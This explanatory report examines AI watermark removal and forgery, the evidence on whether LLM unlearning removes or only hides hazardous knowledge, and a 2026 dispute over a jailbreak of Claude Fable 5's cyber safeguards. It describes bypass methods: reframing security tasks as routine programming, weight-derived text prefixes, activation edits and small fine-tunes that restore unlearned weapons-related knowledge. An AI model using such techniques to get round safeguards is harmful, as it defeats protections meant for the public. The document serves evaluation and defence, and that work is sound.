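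The McConnell case shows that SynthID can survive ordinary handling. It is little evidence about Aloshdenny's tool or UnMarker, because nothing suggests that anyone had tried to remove the mark. One success also doesn't give a survival rate, because people hear about hoaxes in which a fact-checker finds the mark, while a picture that has lost its mark looks just like one that never had it. TNW adds that many image generators, including open-source ones, don't use SynthID at all. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests other checks, such as a reverse image search.

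Gemini, which anyone can ask to check for the mark, has also given wrong answers. In July 2026 the fact-checkers at Lead Stories found that it seemed to give every later file in a chat the same result as the first. Google reported the problem resolved on 16 July, according to Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026).

This error could have ruined a removal test. If a tester uploaded a marked image and then an altered copy in the same chat, Gemini would have reported that the copy was still marked, even if the mark was gone. If the first file was an unmarked photograph, Gemini would have reported that every later image was unmarked too. Anyone who tested SynthID through Gemini before the repair should check whether each image had its own chat. Removal tests also need control images, some marked and some unmarked, to show when the checker itself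 is failing.

### Forged watermarks

A watermark can also fail by appearing where it doesn't belong. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) gives the example of someone who writes offensive text and adds a company's watermark to damage the company's reputation. With images, a forger could put an AI mark on a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. So if Aloshdenny can insert SynthID marks, as he claims, that matters even if his tool is poor at removing them.

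Sadasivan and colleagues tried to forge the green-list watermark. They queried a watermarked model a million times, without the key, and learned enough about its preferences for 181 common words to help a person write text that the detector would flag. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, which means it almost always rated the forgeries as more likely to be machine-written than the model's real output. A detector that had stopped working would score 50%.

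The attack takes a lot of preparation, but the forger has to do it only once. It worked against the simplest version of the scheme, in which the green list depends on a single previous token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend making the list depend on several tokens when the developer wants to keep the rules secret, because the rules are then harder to learn. We therefore can't infer from the 1.3% how easily somebody could forge the watermark in the stronger versions.

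A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery. The rate of one in 30,000 applies to people who write without knowing the green lists, while a forger tries to use words from those lists. Developers have to report a separate rate for people trying to set off the detector.

Making a watermark harder to remove can also make misattribution easier. The inventors calculate that in a 1,000-token text made up entirely of green tokens, with γ = 0.5, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can make at most 400 tokens red. The score would still be 6.3, well above the threshold. This helps people trace machine-written text, but it means that someone could change 20 tokens to turn a harmless answer into a libel, and the detector would still attribute the text to the model. A watermark therefore shows that a model produced much of a text, but not that it produced every sentence.

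### Who gets to run the detector?

Any researcher can install the green-list watermark's detector, set the threshold and read the score, but only the developer can do all three for most commercial watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Google's SynthID checks for text, images and audio gave outsiders only a yes-or-no answer, with no measure of confidence. It tested the open version of SynthID-Text instead, but could not do the same for images or audio.

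The detector's scores would have resolved much of the text dispute, but a yes-or-no answer hides them. With a threshold of 4, a paraphrased passage gets a "no" whether it scores 3.9 or 0.1. In the first case, another page by the same writer would probably reveal the watermark, and in the second it probably wouldn't. Scores would also show whether UnMarker erases an image's watermark or only weakens it to slightly below Google's threshold. If it only weakens the watermark, Google might be able to catch many of the altered images by lowering the threshold, though this would also produce more false positives.

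The developer could settle such a dispute without publishing its detector. It could let an independent tester run the detector on a mix of marked, unmarked and attacked images, without the developer's staff knowing which is which. Other people, who don't know the detector's results, would judge whether each attacked image is still a good copy. If 100 of 200 attacked images lost the mark and remained usable, the 95% Wilson interval for the removal rate would be 43% to 57%. That would refute claims that the attack almost never works or that it nearly always does.

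Measuring the false positive rate takes far more images. If the detector flags none of 200 unmarked photographs, its false positive rate could still be almost 2%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 unmarked images with no false positives. The developer can easily run that many, but the tester should choose the images, because a detector that is accurate on holiday photographs may still flag many unmarked scanned drawings.

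Developers have a good reason to restrict access to their detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues' lowest detection rate, 4.0%, came from an attacker who could check each version and keep the best, and exact scores would help an attacker more than yes-or-no answers do. But Google already lets the public check images through Gemini, so an attacker can learn whether an attempt has worked. Giving a tester a limited number of logged queries would add little to that risk. The developer could also run the detector for the tester, as the organisers of the SDMI contest for music watermarks did in 2000. The tester would then need a way to confirm that the developer was using the same detector and threshold as in its product, for example by including images that the public checker has already assessed.

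## How can one tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge?

Unlike a watermark, knowledge inside a language model has no detector. A developer who says a model has unlearned a dangerous subject can point to its wrong answers as evidence, but a model can answer wrongly despite the knowledge it still contains.

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a jailbreak can get it out. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this makes a model safer, because even a successful jailbreak would extract nothing useful.

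### Three claims about forgetting

A developer who announces that unlearning succeeded may mean that the model does not output the targeted knowledge, that nobody can easily make it do so, or that it does not contain the knowledge.

Instructions alone can stop a model from saying what it knows. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives examples from a chat model that had only been told to act ignorant of Harry Potter. Given a line about Hagrid's love of magical creatures, it replied that it didn't think it had ever heard of that. The paper lists this as correct unlearning, although nobody had changed the model's weights.

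How easily a model can be made to reveal supposedly removed knowledge depends on the attacker. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally hold up against attempts to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning, but current methods often fall short.

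Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would mean for a model not to contain a fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards give no clue as to which year was the true one:

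I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that a model couldn't guess from its other knowledge. Checking it directly would also require training a large model repeatedly with different facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining a modern language model even once without the unwanted data costs too much, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

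### "Who's Harry Potter"

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced about 1,500 names and expressions with generic ones, so that Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, and recorded which words the model predicted next in the altered text. Then they trained it to predict those generic words after the original text. The training took about an hour on one graphics processor. Afterwards the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon".

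On 300 such prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that the training "effectively erases the original text from the model's memory". They also warned that testing with prompts might miss hidden knowledge, and they released the model so others could attack it.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, as Eldan and Russinovich had invited others to do. They found familiarity 77% lower than in the original model, whereas Eldan and Russinovich's published scores imply a drop of about 98%. The use of GPT-4 for marking may explain part of the gap, because Eldan and Russinovich had found it inaccurate and checked their own final results by hand.

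The choice of test made a much bigger difference. A model gets a high familiarity score by using words such as "Hogwarts", which the unlearned model had been trained to avoid. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and slightly better on short answers. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). On easy questions, the probes found the right answer as often in the unlearned model as in the original.

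Still, the unlearned model's familiarity with Harry Potter stayed below the original model's under every attack tried, so the unlearning had some effect. The effect seemed to carry over to Spanish and Russian, although Llama 2 was too weak in those languages for a firm conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the unlearned model readily gave Harry Potter facts when asked plainly in Russian. The two findings are compatible because the first is an average over many prompts, and the second shows that some prompts still draw out the facts.

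Whether the trivia answers count as a failure depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could know much of the plot from Wikipedia, reviews and fan discussions without training on the books. A publisher who only wants the text of the novels gone might not mind those answers. But Eldan and Russinovich had claimed to erase the model's ability to recall "Harry Potter-related content", and the trivia results refute that claim.

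### Weapons knowledge and RMU

Li and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover subjects close to the dangerous material without revealing it.

The unlearning method CUT alters a model's activations. It pushes them in a direction meant to represent a novice when the text concerns a hazardous subject, and otherwise keeps them close to the original model's. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and that of the larger Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%. Their general-knowledge scores fell by 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points, respectively. Later studies tested a related method, RMU, which pushes the activations in a random direction instead.

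Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with probes and with an automated search for a jailbreaking prompt. The probes scored barely above chance, which they took as a sign that CUT does more than mask information. The prompt search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but still got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, the search covered only one question from each of two subjects, and they had not adapted it to the unlearning method.

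Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted their attacks in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions they trained. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, and the other used ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

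| What the attacker can do | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read the activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Add a text prefix, found with access to the weights | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Delete up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Edit the activations while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tune on five examples from the removed subject | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

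RMU resisted only the attack that reads activations, which is similar to the test Li and colleagues had used. It resisted every other attack less well than refusal training, the safeguard it was supposed to improve on. NPO resisted the attacks best, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points.

The 64.7% accuracy is the strongest evidence that RMU had hidden the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the lost accuracy by removing certain directions from the model's activations, without changing its weights. Removing those directions could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

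The table refutes only some of Li and colleagues' claims. They had in mind an attacker who reaches the model through a company's interface, and they acknowledged that CUT doesn't prevent relearning in models that people can download. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed more access than RMU's designers did. Their results refute the idea that RMU erases knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about whether it protects a hosted chatbot.

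### Recovered or taught again?

Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret than edits to the activations, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new information. When Lynch and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, its familiarity with the series came close to the original model's. Some of that knowledge may have been there all along, and some may have come from those sentences.

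Deeb and Roger test whether knowledge was removed or only hidden. A developer makes a model unlearn a set of facts, and an attacker then retrains it on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't supply the answers to the test, so any that come back must already have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger used five groups of 157 questions, retraining on four and testing on the fifth. The unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that a model couldn't pass merely by avoiding one format.

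Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 60% on the held-out facts after retraining on separate ones. It lost 35 points and got 30 back:

(60 − 30) / (65 − 30) ≈ 86%.

So about 86% of the loss was recoverable, which suggests that most of the knowledge was hidden.

Deeb and Roger's headline recovery rate of at least 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the example stays at 65%, the recovery rate is 60/65, or 92%. A model that recovered nothing would still score 30/65, or 46%. A recovery rate of 88% in this example would mean a final accuracy of 57%, or about 78% of the lost accuracy regained. That is still most of the loss, but readers who take 88% to be the share of lost knowledge that returned will overestimate the effect.

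The 88% applies to knowledge that Llama 3 had acquired in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods. For the years of events, they also increased RMU's strength until it ruined the model's ordinary knowledge, and retraining still recovered much of what RMU was supposed to remove. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

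They also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge that is known to be present. They taught a model some invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays restored it to 83%.

If none of the other facts come back, that doesn't prove they were removed. Each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model, so uncovering some wouldn't uncover the others. The test also can't be used for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill improves the rest.

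### A model that never knew

The split works only if the retraining facts reveal nothing about the test facts. One can check this by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned either group. If that model reached 31% in the example above, the retraining would have taught it little about the test facts, and the unlearned model's 60% would be good evidence of hidden knowledge. If it reached 55%, the retraining could account for all but five points of the 60%.

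Deeb and Roger ran this check with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% after retraining, not far above guessing. But they couldn't do the same for historical dates or biology, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without that material. On the birthdays, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, so the best-controlled data gave the weakest evidence of hiding. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by later fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training, which would make tests on invented facts overstate how well unlearning works. That may be right, but the 88% then depends on their judgement that the real facts are independent. That judgement seems safe for dates and somewhat less safe for biology.

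The check can also fail. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a model released before TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. After training on questions about some of these invented authors, the model did significantly better on questions about others it had not been trained on. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess, so anyone running a relearning test on this benchmark could mistake good guessing for recovered knowledge.

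Feng, Xu and colleagues also suspect that the text prefix in Łucki and colleagues' test supplied answers. They calculate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, while 55% accuracy on 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430. A prefix could therefore hold the answers, but the calculation doesn't show that this one did. Łucki and colleagues found theirs using six questions, so there was little chance for it to encode the answers to the other 1,267. Feng, Xu and colleagues also made a copy of a small model memorise the test, then used that copy to search for a prefix. The prefix they found raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is stronger evidence for their suspicion, but the original model already knew some biology, and the prefix may have helped it to use what it knew.

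Their objection about format is stronger. With the prefix, the RMU model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the correct answer only 26.3% of the time. Someone who wants instructions needs written answers. Łucki and colleagues had already reported that the replies they got with such prefixes were often wrong and overconfident.

None of this accounts for the results from editing activations, or for the RMU model's score of 61.6% after Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned it on just ten examples of material it was supposed to keep. Ten unrelated passages could hardly have taught the model the contents of 1,273 questions. (Feng, Xu and colleagues attribute the 62.4% in the table to such harmless examples, but it came from fine-tuning on the removed subject.)

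### Training the missing model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used models with only 100 million parameters, small enough to make the comparison that isn't possible with large models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both English and Korean text. Any test of the bilingual model's ordinary answers would have indicated that it had completely forgotten Korean.

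Training a model that knew Korean to imitate an English-only model did not remove its knowledge of Korean. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The same pattern appeared when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division. Two models can thus give the same answers and contain different knowledge, so no number of wrong answers can establish that knowledge has been removed.

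The experiment also suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn a subject in the usual way and then distil the result into a fresh model, which copies the behaviour but has no hidden knowledge to inherit. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise.

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 only noise is left, with β setting the strength of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the model as it was before the noise was added. At the strongest setting, this matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power. That would still be very expensive for a leading model, but developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning first would add little to the cost.

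The alternative is to keep the material out from the start, as *Deep Ignorance* does by filtering the training data. A filtered model can also help settle disputes about unlearning, by serving as a comparison model that never learned the material. If an unlearned model relearns a subject in 50 steps and a filtered one of the same size needs 5,000, the difference is evidence that the unlearned model still had hidden knowledge. Filters miss some documents, however, so a filtered model may still have learned a little of the subject. Li and colleagues note that users can add hazardous knowledge to a filtered model by fine-tuning it. This would teach the model something new rather than recover hidden knowledge, a distinction that matters for judging the filter but not for public safety.

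### Work from 2026

Several recent papers try to explain why unlearning is easy to undo. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), current methods mainly change the few directions in which a model's activations vary most, and retraining restores those directions first. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general suppress the output while the knowledge stays in the internal representations. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows this happening in a very small network, where restoring a single number partly exposed the suppressed information, but it warns that language models may not behave the same way.

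Tests for traces of suppressed knowledge also need a control. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three topics. After one kind of unlearning, an automated prompt attack never succeeded on any of them. The same attack also never succeeded against the base model, so its failure doesn't show whether the unlearned model still contains the knowledge.

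A capable model might also work out an answer that it neither kept nor relearned. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) applies unlearning to a model's knowledge of a well-known algorithm, then tests whether the model can find it again. The unlearning step rewards the model for not disclosing the algorithm, so an apparent reinvention could be recall of knowledge that was only hidden. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists models' ability to reconstruct knowledge among the limits of unlearning. If a dangerous method follows from ordinary chemistry, removing every mention of it may not stop a strong enough model from working it out.

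### When hiding is enough

Defenders of unlearning can reply that a chatbot's users can't edit the model's activations, delete its weights or fine-tune it. Deeb and Roger partly agree, conceding that safety may only require making the information hard enough to reach. A company that makes this argument is claiming that users can't easily get the model to reveal the information, and it should say that rather than say the information has been removed.

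The reply fails once outsiders have the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. It can also fail if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model through its interface. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before it goes into service. Checking the customer's data for weapons material wouldn't be enough, because the ten examples that restored RMU's score to 61.6% contained none.

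Sometimes an ordinary prompt is enough to recover knowledge that was supposedly removed. Deeb and Roger cite an earlier study in which people jailbroke the unlearning method RMU by hand, although it had resisted many automated attacks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, and plain questions in Russian were enough to recover knowledge from the model trained to forget Harry Potter. If a hosted model is also available for download, an attacker can use the downloaded copy to search for a prefix that elicits the knowledge, then type it into the chatbot.

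A company that relies on its interface therefore has to have skilled people write the test prompts, test in several languages, and require full written answers. Multiple-choice scores could mislead in either direction. The RMU model could choose the right letter but not explain the answer. The Harry Potter model lost its familiarity with the stories but could still answer multiple-choice questions about them.

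## How was the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 resolved?

Claude Fable 5 had dangerous abilities, and its safety depended on safeguards that blocked them. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. At the same time, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Three days after the release, the US government acted on a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and both models went offline.

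### From release to shutdown

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check requests and answers for signs of hacking and other misuse. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. CMOtech UK reports that outside testers invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests.

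Other testers had more success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic published this result with the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The result and Anthropic's claim can both be true if the institute's technique unblocked only a limited range of requests.

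Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days on the market. By presenting a security task as routine programming work, its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

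Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. telling it to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

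### Three readings of a private report

Amazon didn't publish its findings during the dispute, so the public had to rely on what interested parties said about them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's view on X the next day. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Sacks described "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" and could not see how Anthropic could call that minor after its own warnings about Mythos. The most far-reaching claim, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, is that the workaround opened the full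 hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few simple, previously known flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that requiring every developer to recall a model over a finding like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

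Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and created the Pentagon's first programme of rewards for reporting software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then worked by hand, in several steps, to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. "That is not a guardrail bypass," Moussouris wrote. She considered it ordinary defensive work and predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders.

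Anthropic chose Moussouris, and she wanted the controls lifted, so her account isn't neutral. But it is the most detailed one available, and it includes facts that don't help Anthropic, such as the planted flaws, which the company's first statement left out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that an official called her a "radical Democrat", but that description doesn't address anything she wrote about the tests.

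On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so the controls would take a tool from defenders without depriving attackers of much. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* adds that the signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but agreed that any controls should follow from a scientific and transparent process.

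The letter is useful evidence of what experienced defenders think other models can do. It is much weaker evidence about Amazon's findings because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues hadn't read the report.

### The talks and the demand for zero jailbreaks

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Nicholas Carlini, who had broken Sabre and many other defences against adversarial examples, was among those due to meet Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

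One obstacle may have been the standard that officials wanted Anthropic to meet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government was insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Sacks had publicly asked only for a fix to one reported jailbreak. Anthropic could build such a fix and let others test it, but it had no way to prove that no jailbreak remained.

An official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had acknowledged this at launch, but every other developer also releases models knowing they could be jailbroken. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that the important questions are how severe a breach is and how quickly the developer responds.

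The administration had a better argument for treating Anthropic differently. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in a very capable model's safeguards is alarming even if the first thing it lets through is minor, because something worse might follow. That could justify holding Fable 5 to a stricter standard than its rivals, but perfect safeguards would still be impossible.

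Officials relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June they let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was still unclear what they had required of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government accepted a safeguard that Anthropic openly described as imperfect, so it did not ultimately insist on zero jailbreaks.

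### Where the claims really conflicted

Both sides largely agreed that a bypass existed. Anthropic called it "potential" on 12 June, but by 30 June it had written that Amazon had found a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Moussouris disagreed, but by her own account Fable 5 had refused a direct request for the same kind of work. Someone who gets a blocked task done by describing it differently has bypassed the safeguard, even if the developer should never have blocked it.

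Nobody published a success rate, and the number of separate findings is uncertain. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials, while Fox Business reports that Amazon and five others found a workaround. Anthropic understood that the government had seen one potential jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an independent hacker claimed another that same week, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

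Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique was simple. The technique's simplicity helped Anthropic's case only if the output was harmless, because if the technique had given access to Mythos 5's best abilities, its simplicity would have made the problem worse.

The two sides disagreed about the technique's severity. One said it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, and the other said it exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. Officials published no example to support the first claim, and CyberScoop reports that several experts saw no demonstration of anyone reaching the dangerous new capabilities. CNAS still considered the severity unresolved on 26 June.

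The two accounts of whether Amodei refused to act may be compatible. Sacks said officials had offered Anthropic a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, describes about a day of attempts to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. Anthropic could have switched the model off within 90 minutes, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in that time. It may therefore have refused to withdraw the model without refusing to fix it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first answered that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. The company's side denies this, and nobody has published a record of the calls.

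### What the comparison with other models leaves open

For its main evidence on severity, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Many less capable models could identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model among them, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

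If that is right, Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Amazon and the government both had the report and could have run the same test.

But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon used. Some were already public, so they might have been in a model's training data. Others were planted, and outsiders don't know how hard they were to find. A test that every model passes can't show which is best. The same bypass might have helped Fable 5 find much harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would have missed.

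A test on harder code would distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose Mythos 5 finds 40 of 50 difficult flaws and Opus 4.8 finds five. If Fable 5 with the bypass also found about 40, the claim that the bypass had unlocked Mythos 5's abilities would be largely right, at least for finding flaws. If it found about five, Anthropic would be right. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers gave their requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, so the private report may already contain part of this comparison, though on easier code.

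The word "could" also leaves the success rate unclear. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of attempts, the instructions each model received or the rule for deciding that two demonstrations were the same. Without the planted code and the prompts, outsiders can't repeat the test.

Anthropic ran the comparison while its most valuable product was offline, so it had an interest in the result. That is a reason to want to see the numbers, though not to assume the result is wrong, particularly when outside experts expected something similar.

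### A break inside the safety margin

Anthropic's second argument for calling the bypass minor was based on how it sets its classifiers. It has them block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Imagine a classifier that scores requests from 0 for safe to 100 for dangerous, where truly harmful requests score above 80. The developer could block everything above 80 but chooses to block everything above 50. A disguise that lowers every score by 20 points would get a request that deserves 60 past the classifier, while one that deserves 90 would still score 70 and fail. The user has bypassed the classifier but reached only the margin. (These numbers are invented, and real disguises don't lower every score equally.)

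Anthropic places Amazon's technique in the margin, along with every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June. The idea of a margin is sound and explains how a bypass can be real without being dangerous. But it also gives developers an easy excuse, because after any break they can say the blocked request was harmless. Outsiders can check that claim only if the developer has said in advance which requests it considers harmful.

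Anthropic published a detailed list after Fable 5 had returned. Under that list, finding a flaw is low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and high-risk if they can't. Whether Amazon's flaws were in the margin therefore depends on the comparison with other models. If that comparison is wrong, this second argument fails too.

The exploit demonstration fits less well with Anthropic's later description of the whole episode as routine defensive work. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says in the accompanying text that it blocks automatic exploit generation. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they centred on the model's ability to write such "proofs of concept". In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of flaws.

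Moussouris's description suggests why. A script that checks whether a repair works may have to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired code, so someone else could use the same few lines to begin an attack. How dangerous they are depends on how much more work it would take to harm a real system, and nobody has published the code. Still, Anthropic says it means to block requests for working exploits. Eight weaker models could write the same demonstration, which is a good reason to think it did little harm but doesn't put it in the low-risk category.

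### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not an adaptive attack on the new classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested.

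Requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just reported could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the classifier barely hinders an attacker who wants only what Amazon obtained. It would matter more if the technique could also give access to capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which the comparison didn't test.

Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure. Even a small increase could be noticeable. Suppose that 20 of every million coding requests use the technique to prepare an attack, and that the classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop practically all 20, but it would also divert about 5,000 legitimate requests to Opus 4.8, or 250 for each attack request. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model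 for defenders, and Anthropic's admission partly supports this. The size of the effect depends on the missing figure and on how much worse Opus 4.8 is at the diverted work.

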